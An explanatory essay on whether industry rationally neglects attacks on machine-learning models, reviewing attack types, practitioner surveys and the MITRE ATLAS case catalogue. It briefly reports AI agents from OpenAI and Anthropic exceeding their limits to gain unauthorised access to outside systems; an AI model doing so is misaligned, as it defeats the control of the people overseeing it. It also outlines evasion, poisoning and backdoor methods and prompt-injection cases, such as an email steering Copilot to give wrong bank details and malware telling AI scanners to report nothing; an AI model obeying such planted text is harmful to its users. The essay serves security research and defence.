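# Is it rational for industry to neglect attacks on machine learning?

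## What is adversarial machine learning, and what would make neglect rational?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine-learning model learns or predicts, and of defences against them. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers give a spam filter, for instance, many emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", and an algorithm adjusts the filter's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly match the labels. Anyone who can tamper with those emails or work out which words the filter relies on can make it fail. Researchers demonstrated this against spam filters in 2004. The field grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition.

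The literature has since become enormous. The researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often with an optimising algorithm, to cause a chosen or wrong output. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University now continues it with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, which by 1 September 2026 had picked out another 2,806 papers. (The cut-off is a score of 40%, so a few of those probably don't belong.)

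There are far fewer recorded victims. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen anyone circumvent their AI systems. Five described something that counted as an attack on a model, and two of them doubted it was intentional. Many firms neglect the threat, meaning that they spend little or nothing on defences specific to machine learning, either by choice or because nobody considered it.

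Perhaps the firms are right, and the attacks researchers have studied for two decades hardly ever happen outside the laboratory. Or perhaps they do happen and nobody notices. Part of the gap between researchers and firms may also come from what researchers choose to study. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) draws on several earlier studies to argue that research mostly tests single models for one kind of weakness, while practitioners run whole systems and worry about other kinds.

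### How the attacks work

A machine learning model learns from examples during training, and people use it on new inputs during deployment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, is the standard catalogue of attacks. It groups them partly by the stage they target.

**Evasion** strikes a deployed model. The attacker changes an input so that the trained model misjudges it. In one well-known experiment researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and an image classifier misread the signs although any driver would have recognised them. In the usual mathematical statement, x is the original input, f is the model and y is the right answer. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

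‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where ε is a cap on the size of the change. A common cap for images lets each pixel shift by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale that runs to 255, which most people would not see. To find x′, the attacker computes how the model's error would respond if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, nudges every pixel in the direction that makes the error grow, and repeats, pulling the image back inside the cap whenever it strays. The result is an adversarial example. Evasion doesn't need any of this machinery, though. A spammer who misspells "lottery" to slip past a filter has also carried out an evasion attack.

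In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, researchers wrote spam emails containing many words that normally appear in legitimate mail. A filter trained on enough of these emails learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks so many legitimate messages that it becomes unusable.

A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, and attackers usually plant it by poisoning. In BadNets, the first such attack (2017), researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The model learned to associate the patch with that class and classified any image with the patch accordingly. This kind of backdoor requires the attacker to act at both stages, first accessing the training data to plant the association and later getting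 the trigger into the deployed model's input.

Attacks on privacy and ownership also happen after training. **Model inversion** reconstructs facts about the training data from a model's outputs or parameters. Suppose a face-recognition model gives a confidence score for each employee of a company. An attacker can start from a blank image and keep altering it to raise one employee's score until it resembles that person's face. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this kind of inversion cannot recover the actual training images.

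**Membership inference** has the narrower aim of determining whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so an attacker who has somebody's medical record can run it through the model and check whether the error falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, correctly inferring that a person's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

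In **model extraction**, the attacker copies a model's abilities by querying it and training another model on its answers. Somebody might send thousands of sentences to a commercial translation service and use the sentences and their translations to train a rival. The owner's servers keep running, but the owner loses exclusive use of an expensive asset.

Language models have brought a further attack, prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

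### What the attacker can see

An attacker using the pixel-nudging method above needs the model's parameters to compute which way to nudge. Security researchers call this white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might, for instance, guess the design of an image classifier because so many firms start from the same publicly available networks.

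The difference matters because it determines where the attacker's effort goes. With white-box access, the attack is reliable and takes little compute, so nearly all the effort goes into getting hold of the model. If the model sits on a company's servers, the attacker has to break in, and an intruder who has done that usually has better options than computing adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of a medical scan. An attacker could in principle alter the pixels so that a model reports cancer where there is none, but altering the patient's record achieves the same result with far less effort. The argument no longer holds when a firm ships the model inside a product. Antivirus companies, for example, put their detectors on home computers, where anyone who installs the software can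 take the detector apart at leisure.

A black-box attacker instead has to send queries and accept uncertainty about whether the attack will work. One approach is to probe the model with slightly different inputs and infer from its answers which changes help. Another is to train a substitute model, attack that with white-box methods, and hope that the same input fools the real target. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent probing techniques typically succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries, but the defender can log, charge for or cut off those queries. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed systems with millions of users and found that, even with full access to the code and models, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Partial knowledge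 of a model also helps much less than full knowledge. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation under realistic conditions in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for white-box attacks.

Raff and colleagues give a verdict for the average firm on each combination of attack type and access. They use "inversion" broadly, to cover model theft as well as leaks of training data.

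| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that an attack could happen, but defenders have effective tools against it other than retraining the model to resist attack. "Impractical" means that the information the attacker needs would cost too much to get. The grid is useful only as a set of hypotheses, because Raff and colleagues based the probabilities on their own judgement of each scenario rather than on counts of incidents.

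### Two kinds of neglect

Raff and colleagues also insist on distinguishing robustness from security, and much of the confusion about neglect comes from treating them as the same.

A robust model is one trained so that small hostile changes to its input rarely alter its output. Developers usually generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the correct answer for each. A firm can have good reasons not to do this. Robust models cost more to train and tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They also don't resist small hostile changes very well. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to small, bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of effort. Real attackers also have no reason to keep their changes within that bound. Evtimov and colleagues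 reviewed deployed systems and concluded that the adversarial examples researchers most often study are not a significant concern in practice, because cruder attacks are more likely and the known defences give no guarantee against them.

Having no security plan for AI at all is a different matter. A plan starts with a threat model, which describes who might want to abuse the system, what they can do, how they would do it, and how bad the result would be. The measures that follow from it are mostly ordinary security work. A firm can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label to detect later tampering. It can require an account before anyone queries the model. It can check a random sample of predictions by hand, which gives a rough upper limit on how many attacks could be getting through. Raff and colleagues concede that such measures take staff time and inconvenience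 users, but none of them makes the model less accurate. The measures also address problems that robust training can't. The weaknesses Evtimov and colleagues found were often in the code that combined the outputs of several models, and improving each model would not have fixed them.

So the first kind of neglect can be sensible where the second is not, but only if the firm avoids the second. A firm can only know that it doesn't need a robust model if somebody has worked out who could attack it and how, and working that out is the start of a plan.

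In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had cyber security measures for the risks that come with it. A third of the group had no intention of adopting any, according to the legal site Alston Privacy. World Economic Forum figures look better, with the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rising from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The two surveys used different questions, and neither separates attacks on models from the other risks of using AI, so they give only a rough range for how common neglect is.

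Low spending on defences does not prove that a firm is ignorant of attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) considers the objection that defences go unused because they are hard to fit into real systems, slow them down, or require changes to hardware and workflows. A firm that rejected a defence for these reasons has made a decision, even if it spends the same amount as a firm that never considered one.

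### Expected loss, and three tests

The natural way to judge such a decision is by expected loss, which is the probability p of a successful attack multiplied by its cost c. A defence that lowers the probability to q is worth its price d when (p − q) × c is greater than d.

The same low probability of attack, p, can make neglect rational for one firm but not another, because their losses from an attack differ. People who defend neglect usually point to the base rate, which is how often attacks occur among all systems, or all uses, in a given period, and say that it is tiny. Suppose one firm in 500 suffers a successful attack in a given year. An attack on a film recommendation service would cost it $20,000 in embarrassment and repairs, while an attack on a firm that checks identities for banks would let through $30 million of fraud. Their expected losses are $40 and $60,000 a year. A defence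 that costs $25,000 a year and halves the probability of an attack would save the film service $20 a year and the identity checker $30,000, so it is worth buying only for the identity checker.

Costs this lopsided are plausible. Raff and colleagues compare two mistaken loan approvals. If the approval was an ordinary error, the borrower may return the money, or a court can compel repayment. If an attacker engineered it, the money may already be in a jurisdiction that will not cooperate, and the loss can be orders of magnitude larger.

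The unit used to state the risk of attack also matters. A one-in-a-million chance per year that anyone attacks a given system is reassuring. But if one in a million queries is hostile, a service that answers ten million queries a day receives ten attacks a day.

Whether neglect is rational then comes down to three tests, which can give different answers about the same firm.

The first is whether the firm's beliefs about the threat are well founded. About half of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed thought an attack in the next twelve months unlikely. Some gave reasons that one could check, most often that no outsider could reach their training data. Others were confused. Five dismissed evasion for reasons that concerned their training data, which evasion never touches, so their belief could be true only by luck. A lack of past incidents is also weak evidence that the risk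 is low enough to ignore. If 139 independent firms each faced the one-in-500 risk above, there would be about a three-in-four chance that none of them suffered an attack in a given year. The identity checker could ask all of them, hear of no incidents, and still be wrong to turn down the defence.

The second test is whether the firm's choice serves its own interest, given its beliefs. The film service passes if it declines the defence, but the identity checker fails if it does the same. If the identity checker had good evidence that the true rate was one in 2,000, the defence would save it only $7,500 a year, and declining would serve its interest too.

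The third test is whether the choice also serves the people affected. If the rate is again one in 500, but the banks and their customers bear $29 million of the $30 million loss, the identity checker's own expected loss falls to $2,000 a year. The defence would save it only $1,000 of that, so spending $25,000 on it would make no financial sense for the company. Yet the defence would still have left the company, the banks and their customers $5,000 a year better off in total.

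## What do firms leave undone, and why?

Interviews with people who build machine-learning systems repeatedly show that hardly any of them defend the models themselves. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the people who built the models and those who secured the infrastructure at 28 organisations; sometimes one person did both. The paper's introduction reports that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, but its results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. All 28 called the security of their AI important to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of the attacks and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

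These organisations should have been better prepared than most. All had fairly mature machine-learning programmes, 22 worked in sensitive fields such as banking and health care, and ten were cybersecurity organisations. Even so, a security analyst at one of them said attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with fraudulent emails and malware.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues found a similar result among individual practitioners in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023). They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing platform Upwork, and did not mention security in the advertisement to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence, and none monitored a running model for attacks.

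A 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness. Grosse and colleagues report that it covered 83 people, while *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as 72. The survey combined attacks on models, privacy and ordinary computer security into a single awareness score, so a low score could mean ignorance of any of them.

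Some firms have defences that they don't think of as defences. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 practitioners at European firms with fewer than 200 staff to draw how data moved through their systems and mark where somebody could attack. Eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on a model harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason. Three, for example, had people checking the system's work for purposes unrelated to attackers. A firm like this can spend nothing on machine-learning security and still have some protection, although the study did not test how well the measures worked.

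### What 139 practitioners had seen

The largest of these studies is the anonymous survey by Grosse and colleagues. They recruited its 139 participants through their own contacts and online communities, mostly in Europe and the United States. About 80% said they knew machine learning, and 29% said they knew about attacks on it.

Twenty-four people (17%) reported that somebody had circumvented an AI system at their organisation, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. But most of the 24 did not describe an attack on a model. Nine gave too little detail to tell what had happened, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

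The remaining five attacks were on models. One participant said that users spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances in a job search. The two who doubted that anyone had acted on purpose described self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths. Another wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The last described sabotage by a partner firm's employees, who were supposed to label training data but stalled or spoiled the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

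So only three of the 139, about 2%, described an attack on a model without doubting that it was deliberate. If the vehicle incidents were also deliberate, and all nine uninformative answers were about attacks on models, the share would be 10%. The survey's question about attacks also missed some that came up elsewhere. In reply to a later question about membership inference, one participant described a case of evasion, in which users tried out different comments to learn what triggered a spam and abuse filter, then shared the results.

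Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges before mentioning any specific attack. They labelled 21 answers as about attacks on models, 35 as ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 as worries about data, many of them vague. Seven people named poisoning, three named evasion and one named model extraction.

Firms seemed to respond to the threats they perceived. Participants reported more protective measures, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, if they had seen a circumvention, thought an attack likely, or worked where models had been in use for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. These associations are some evidence that firms don't neglect the problem blindly, though the cause could run the other way, since a firm with an incident-response team is more likely to notice an incident.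 The measures were also general, so the results don't show that anyone had trained a robust model.

### Judgements about risk

Grosse and colleagues showed participants short descriptions of attacks, without the technical names, to find out why people dismissed particular ones. Participants rated each attack's relevance and explained the rating in their own words. The table counts the main reasons they gave for calling an attack irrelevant. One answer could contain several reasons. A dash means that Grosse and colleagues did not report that reason for that attack.

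| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't reach the data or model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Attack doesn't fit this use | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Attacker lacks a motive or isn't credible | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Defence or human check in place | 10 | 4 | – | – |
| Attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
| Training data isn't sensitive | – | – | 9 | – |
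| Model is soon replaced | – | – | – | 3 |

Nearly all of these are judgements about risk that belong in a threat model, and some are convincing. One participant's firm trained its model on clinical studies it ran itself, which leaves an outsider little chance to poison the data. Another worked with podcast recordings held by several distributors, so an attacker would have to corrupt copies at more than one of them. Membership inference also reveals very little when the training data is already public.

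A good reason for dismissing one attack can make another more likely. One participant saw no point in worrying about model extraction because the model would probably run on customers' devices, where a potential attacker would know it anyway. That may be a sensible reason not to keep the model secret, but running it on those devices would also give anyone who buys one white-box access, the best position from which to attempt evasion.

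The claim that nobody would want to attack is harder to judge. Seven of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One of them, who worked in medicine, could not see what anybody would gain by fooling the model. That may be true of that model, but people who build a system are not necessarily good at imagining how to profit from breaking it. Another interviewee, who dealt with cybersecurity, had seen plenty of "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud" that exploited gaps in the AI or the processes around it, but suspected that these criminals had never heard of adversarial machine learning.

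Some practitioners weren't worried about attacks because they had seen few or none. One of Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees worked on a service that let users upload images, and knew that some might try to get around its rules. The interviewee wasn't concerned about poisoning because the firm had not seen much of it yet. A lack of observed attacks is good evidence only if the firm would have noticed them, and Mink and colleagues' interviews suggest that many firms wouldn't. Some of their participants tracked a model's accuracy, compared recent data with last month's, or waited for clients to report errors. These checks might catch poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy, but they could easily miss a few altered inputs that each produce one wrong answer.

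Still, leaving a model undefended is not always a mistake. Several participants in Mink and colleagues' study forecast sales, and one classified oil and gas reserves. In work like this, there may be no outsider who supplies inputs or would profit from a wrong answer. Mink and colleagues looked for barriers to defence, which presupposes that defences are missing where they ought to exist. We can't tell from their interviews how many of the 20 people without a defence needed one.

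### Ignorance

Other practitioners had not judged the risk at all, or had misunderstood how the attacks work when they judged it. An engineer in Mink and colleagues' study worked for a company that let clients send inputs to its models over the internet. The engineer thought that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers before using adversarial examples, but any client could develop them just by sending inputs.

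A data scientist in banking made a related mistake. Clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, and the data scientist expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. But a client can try to extract information about the training data through permitted queries, without having to get past the security team.

Both errors come from thinking of attacks on models as ordinary break-ins, a habit that Bieringer and colleagues also found. When the researchers mentioned backdoors, one participant thought of malicious code hidden in a software package. Another said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the model, although the data that could be used to poison it came from users. The instinct is understandable, because an ordinary break-in may well be the more likely threat. But it becomes dangerous when people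 rely on passwords and encryption to stop an attacker who doesn't need to log in.

Practitioners also assume that someone else has dealt with the problem. Many of the security analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected popular machine-learning software, such as Google's TensorFlow, to already be hardened against these attacks. Ten of the 28 organisations relied on models that cloud companies ran for them, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

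People stay ignorant of attacks on models partly because their work rarely requires them to learn about the subject. Mink and colleagues' participants learned new skills when a project, a client or a compliance rule required it, but those requirements almost never included attacks on models. None had encountered the subject in an online course. Three had covered it at university, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a specific defence. Others had come across it by chance in podcasts or on social media.

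Some of this ignorance is arguably rational. Machine learning researchers publish far more than anyone can read, and studying data poisoning takes time from work the employer has asked for. But this justifies the employee's choice better than the firm's. Nobody had assigned the banking data scientist to study the attacks, but the bank had client data at stake and could have assigned someone.

### Nobody's job

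In many firms, no one is specifically assigned to protect machine learning models. When Mink and colleagues asked their participants who was responsible for this, only one reported a dedicated team. Others named the security programmers, the IT department, the web developers or the owner of the company. Of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study, four likewise passed the responsibility to another team or to the client.

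The division of labour makes this worse. Poisoned data enters when a firm collects training data, but the damage comes months later, when the model is in use, and different teams often handle the two stages. Some of the data scientists in Mink and colleagues' study did not know how their data was gathered, and one data engineer knew little about the models that would use the data. Several participants treated data as safe because it came from inside the company, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

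Participants also cited time and money. Projects ran on short schedules, and a military contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. One analyst said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because mistakes cost it money, so the security staff would have to find another way. Another participant thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse.

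Cost and lost accuracy are legitimate reasons not to adopt a defence, but when nobody is responsible, nobody weighs them against the risk. The firm can then end up with a risk that no one chose to accept, even if every employee does their own job sensibly.

### Do experts worry too much?

People who know more about the attacks take them more seriously, as we would expect if neglect came mostly from ignorance. Grosse and colleagues compared the 40 participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning with the 99 who did not. The first group rated the real attacks as significantly more relevant and reported more protective measures.

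However, experts may overrate the importance of their own subject. Years of studying poisoning teach a person to see opportunities for it, and people who already worry about attacks are more likely to study them. Grosse and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their knowledgeable participants had not seen significantly more circumventions than the others, so greater experience of attacks does not explain their greater concern.

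Grosse and colleagues partly checked this by including an invented attack in their survey, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. Knowledgeable participants did not rate the fake attack significantly higher than other people did, so they were not simply alarmed by anything that sounded hostile. But recognising a nonsensical attack takes only some technical understanding, which doesn't reveal how often real attacks happen. The knowledgeable group also didn't consider an attack in the next year significantly more likely. They may have worried more because they better understood what a successful attack could do, which would raise their estimate of the damage but not of the probability.

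Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. They found that concern about attacks on models was associated with education or work experience in security, but not in machine learning. This fits the pattern in the interviews, where people who built models saw security as somebody else's field, but it is very weak evidence. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, was 0.035 for security experience and 0.056 for machine-learning experience. These values hardly differ, though they fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 cut-off. Kakkad and colleagues also ran six such tests, and neither security result would be significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

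More recent interviews show that people can know about the attacks and still use language models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held from January 2025 to April 2026, with 25 staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks and respond to intrusions. The interviews were about the teams' own use of language models. Many participants brought up prompt injection and poisoning, though neither was on the researchers' prepared list of risks. One red team member had used a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to access every employee's salary data.

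Many of these people still wanted to adopt language models. They said that attackers and competitors were already using them and that waiting wasn't realistic. All but one distrusted the companies that provide the models, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their security work, so ignorance can't explain their choice. A firm that expects to lose customers by waiting may be right to accept the risk of an attack, but its customers would share the damage because their logs and incident records pass through the model.

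Thurner and colleagues interviewed only security staff with experience of language models, who are likely to know far more about the risks than the average developer. Their interviews therefore don't show that industry as a whole takes such attacks more seriously than it did in 2020, when the analyst found them futuristic.

### Whom these samples represent

None of these interviews and surveys used a random sample of firms, and their recruiting methods bias the results in different directions. Grosse and colleagues recruited by messaging members of online communities, one of them devoted to software for testing models against attacks, so they probably reached an unusually knowledgeable group. Nine people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or the topic did not concern them. Up to a quarter of the participants may have been academics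 with no industry experience, which could have lowered the number of attacks reported. The freelancers whom Mink and colleagues recruited were mostly young, and some worked in places with no security department to ask.

Even if the 139 practitioners had been a random sample, five reports of attacks on models would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 1% and 8%. The interview studies are too small to support percentages, but they are better evidence about the reasons for inaction. People recruited through Upwork, through start-up databases and by Microsoft's researchers all expected somebody else to take care of the problem, so this attitude is unlikely to be limited to one sample.

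Large companies are particularly hard to study. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals, and both refused after internal risk assessments. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 18 large organisations, but their paper dates from 2020, before most firms used language models.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) worked from public documents in *Unmitigated?*, so they did not need anyone's cooperation. They collected 539 annual reports and other documents for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. A language model made the initial classifications and people checked every one.

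Of the 100 largest companies, 15 acknowledged that attackers could exploit weaknesses in AI systems, while 35 acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks or weapons. Saeri and colleagues estimate that only 2.4% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged weaknesses in AI systems, with an uncertainty range of 1.5% to 6.4%. The estimate is so low because just one of the 100 companies sampled from the other 900 mentioned such weaknesses.

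A company can defend its models without telling the public, and it may prefer not to reveal its weaknesses. It can also publish a warning and do nothing about it. The documents are therefore poor evidence of how many companies neglect the problem, and they contain little detail about what companies do. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to tell which risk it addressed.

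## How often are deployed models attacked?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers target deployed models. A base rate requires counts of both the attacks and the systems open to attack, and no public source provides both. The existing collections of cases were set up for other purposes, such as teaching defenders about new attack methods or tracking the harm that AI does.

### What the collections record

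The US non-profit research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and the collection closest to the subject. Its July release contained 68 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). MITRE labels 18 of them "incidents" and 50 "exercises", which are demonstrations by outside researchers or by a company's own red team, the people it asks to attack its systems to find weaknesses. In a typical exercise from 2024, the security firm Zenity sent an email that led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to give out the wrong bank details for a payment. An "incident" doesn't always involve bad intentions. In one of the 18, an outside researcher gained access to the private code of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI through a badly configured server.

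Companies and researchers submit the cases. When the catalogue began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, its maintainers asked submitters to consider whether the attack had compromised a machine-learning system, whether the target was a commercial system in production, and whether they had permission to publish. A case could meet these conditions without a hostile attacker or a victim. The maintainers also applied the conditions loosely. One early case describes how researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from published information, which is not an attack on a production system.

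The AI Incident Database covers much more than security. It collects reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system harmed somebody or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to include it. The database is far larger than ATLAS, with the alleged 2024 theft of access to cloud-based language models listed as entry 898. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents and hazards from news coverage. The AI Vulnerability Database lists weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

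A database of harms is a poor source for counting attacks. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the OECD defines an AI incident as an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred. In 2025 somebody planted instructions to delete users' files in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped the code from running, so the attack caused no harm. In 2026, AI agents (language models that take actions through tools, over several steps, with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Those incidents caused harm, but nobody had attacked the models.

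The collections also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some incidents more than once. Every collection except possibly the OECD's monitor includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016.

A collection of attacks can also grow without attacks becoming more frequent. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), so it more than doubled in ten months. Over roughly the same period, MITRE made cases easier to submit, switched to monthly releases and worked with 16 companies to expand the catalogue (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). Some of the new entries describe old events. For example, phishers tried to fool a commercial detector in December 2022, but MITRE didn't add the case until September 2025.

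### How many cases were real attacks?

In 2023, Raff and colleagues examined the ATLAS cases to learn about real risk. They counted an attack as real if it happened outside academia, the target organisation did not want it, and the perpetrator meant harm. They dropped cases that had no detailed source besides ATLAS or in which people had done everything by hand, such as Tay. They then added some well-known examples that others had presented as practical. This gave them eight cases, five of them from ATLAS.

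Next, they checked each of the eight for six problems:

- **Easier route:** the attacker could have reached the same goal more simply.
- **Goal not met:** the attack would not give a real attacker what they wanted.
- **Ordinary defence:** measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
- **Academic only:** it took place on curated data, without a full system around the model.
- **No malice:** academics attacked a real or realistic system, and it is unclear who else would want to.
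- **Disclosed:** a third party found the weakness and told the victim, who fixed it, so criminals may never have used it.

| Case | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Adding harmless-looking text to malware to fool Cylance's antivirus software | Disclosed |
| Copying a translation service through its answers | Goal not met, academic only, no malice |
| Exposed code and data at Clearview AI | Disclosed |
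| A printed sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition | Easier route, goal not met, academic only |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Goal not met, disclosed |
| Fooling face recognition at a Chinese tax office | Ordinary defence |
| Microsoft's Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None |
| Sound that fools a voice-identification system | Goal not met, ordinary defence, academic only |

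The Bing case was the only one without a problem, and Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described. Raff and colleagues add that neither company needed machine learning for what it did.

The tax-office case shows that not all of the six problems are reasons to doubt that an attack was real. Two people used stolen photographs and faked video to pass the face check, then collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues object that fingerprints or registration in person would have made this much harder. That is a good reason not to spend money on a robust model, but it doesn't mean the attack wasn't real.

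### Cases added since 2023

MITRE has added 51 cases since then, 38 of them exercises. Raff and colleagues would have doubted all 38, because the researchers behind them meant no harm. Some exercises do show that an attack would work on the public. In January 2026 a researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for the AI assistant ClawdBot, and 16 people downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. A criminal could have done the same, but the experiment does not measure how many criminals try.

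The other 13 are incidents, but six are ordinary cybercrime that happens to involve AI. Intruders hijacked exposed computers that ran AI workloads, and thieves used stolen credentials to get into other people's cloud models. Others hid malware in downloadable model files, or published a counterfeit email tool that secretly copied users' messages to its author. In the other two, attackers used a language-model service as a tool, once to write commands for malware and once to hide communications with it. The Amazon case is borderline because the attacker planted instructions for an AI agent, but got them into the product by abusing an access token for the source code.

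In the remaining six, somebody deliberately tried to defeat or copy a model:

- A fraudster passed the face check of the identity-verification company ID.me by wearing wigs that matched the photos on forged driving licences, and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.
- Phishers altered company logos and got past an image classifier, though other parts of the detection system caught their pages.
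- A criminal group sold ProKYC, a tool that fakes identity documents and selfie videos to pass identity checks at financial firms.
- Somebody wrote prototype malware containing a note that told AI scanners to report that they had found nothing. It did not work on the models that the security firm Check Point tested.
- Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on the answers of Anthropic's Claude, according to Anthropic.
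- A group called Storm-2139 ran tools that got around the safeguards on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, so that customers could make illicit images.

The last two and ProKYC would pass Raff and colleagues' filter. The other three would not, because the fraudster, the phishers and the malware writer worked by hand. Excluding manual work makes sense for deciding whether firms need models that resist computed attacks, which was Raff and colleagues' purpose, but less sense for estimating how often models are attacked, since someone can defeat a face check with a wig as well as with an algorithm.

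If we include manual attacks, three older ATLAS incidents also qualify: Tay, the tax-office fraud, and a flood of altered ransomware samples uploaded for unknown reasons to the virus-sharing site VirusTotal. That makes nine cases in about ten years, but one case can cover many attacks. The ID.me fraudster alone filed at least 180 false claims.

The most routine attacks are also missing from ATLAS. Spammers have reworded messages to get past filters for more than two decades, yet the only spam-filter case in ATLAS is the Proofpoint demonstration. ATLAS is meant to teach defenders about methods, so people have little reason to submit another example of a familiar one.

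### What five reports among 139 people can support

A survey at least has a known number of people in it. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 5 of 139 practitioners described an attack on a model, which is 3.6%. A 95% confidence interval gives a sense of how far chance could have moved that figure: if we repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. With so few reports, the Wilson formula works better than the textbook "plus or minus":

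(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 5/139, n is 139, and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The result is 1.5% to 8.1%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and other uncertainties are larger. Without the two people who doubted that anyone had acted on purpose, the interval is 0.7% to 6.2%. If the nine who gave too little detail had also seen attacks on models, it would be 6% to 16%. None of these intervals corrects for participants choosing to take part.

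The figure is also hard to turn into a rate for deployed models. Participants reported any circumvention they had ever seen, without being limited to the past year, and two of them could have worked at the same firm. Only about 50 said their organisation had had models in production for at least a year, and many of the others may have had little for an attacker to target. If all five reports came from those 50, the share would be 10%, with an interval of 4% to 21%.

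### Why counts run low

Collections of attacks are incomplete because some attacks go unnoticed, some are noticed but not recognised as attacks on a model, and some are recognised but never reported.

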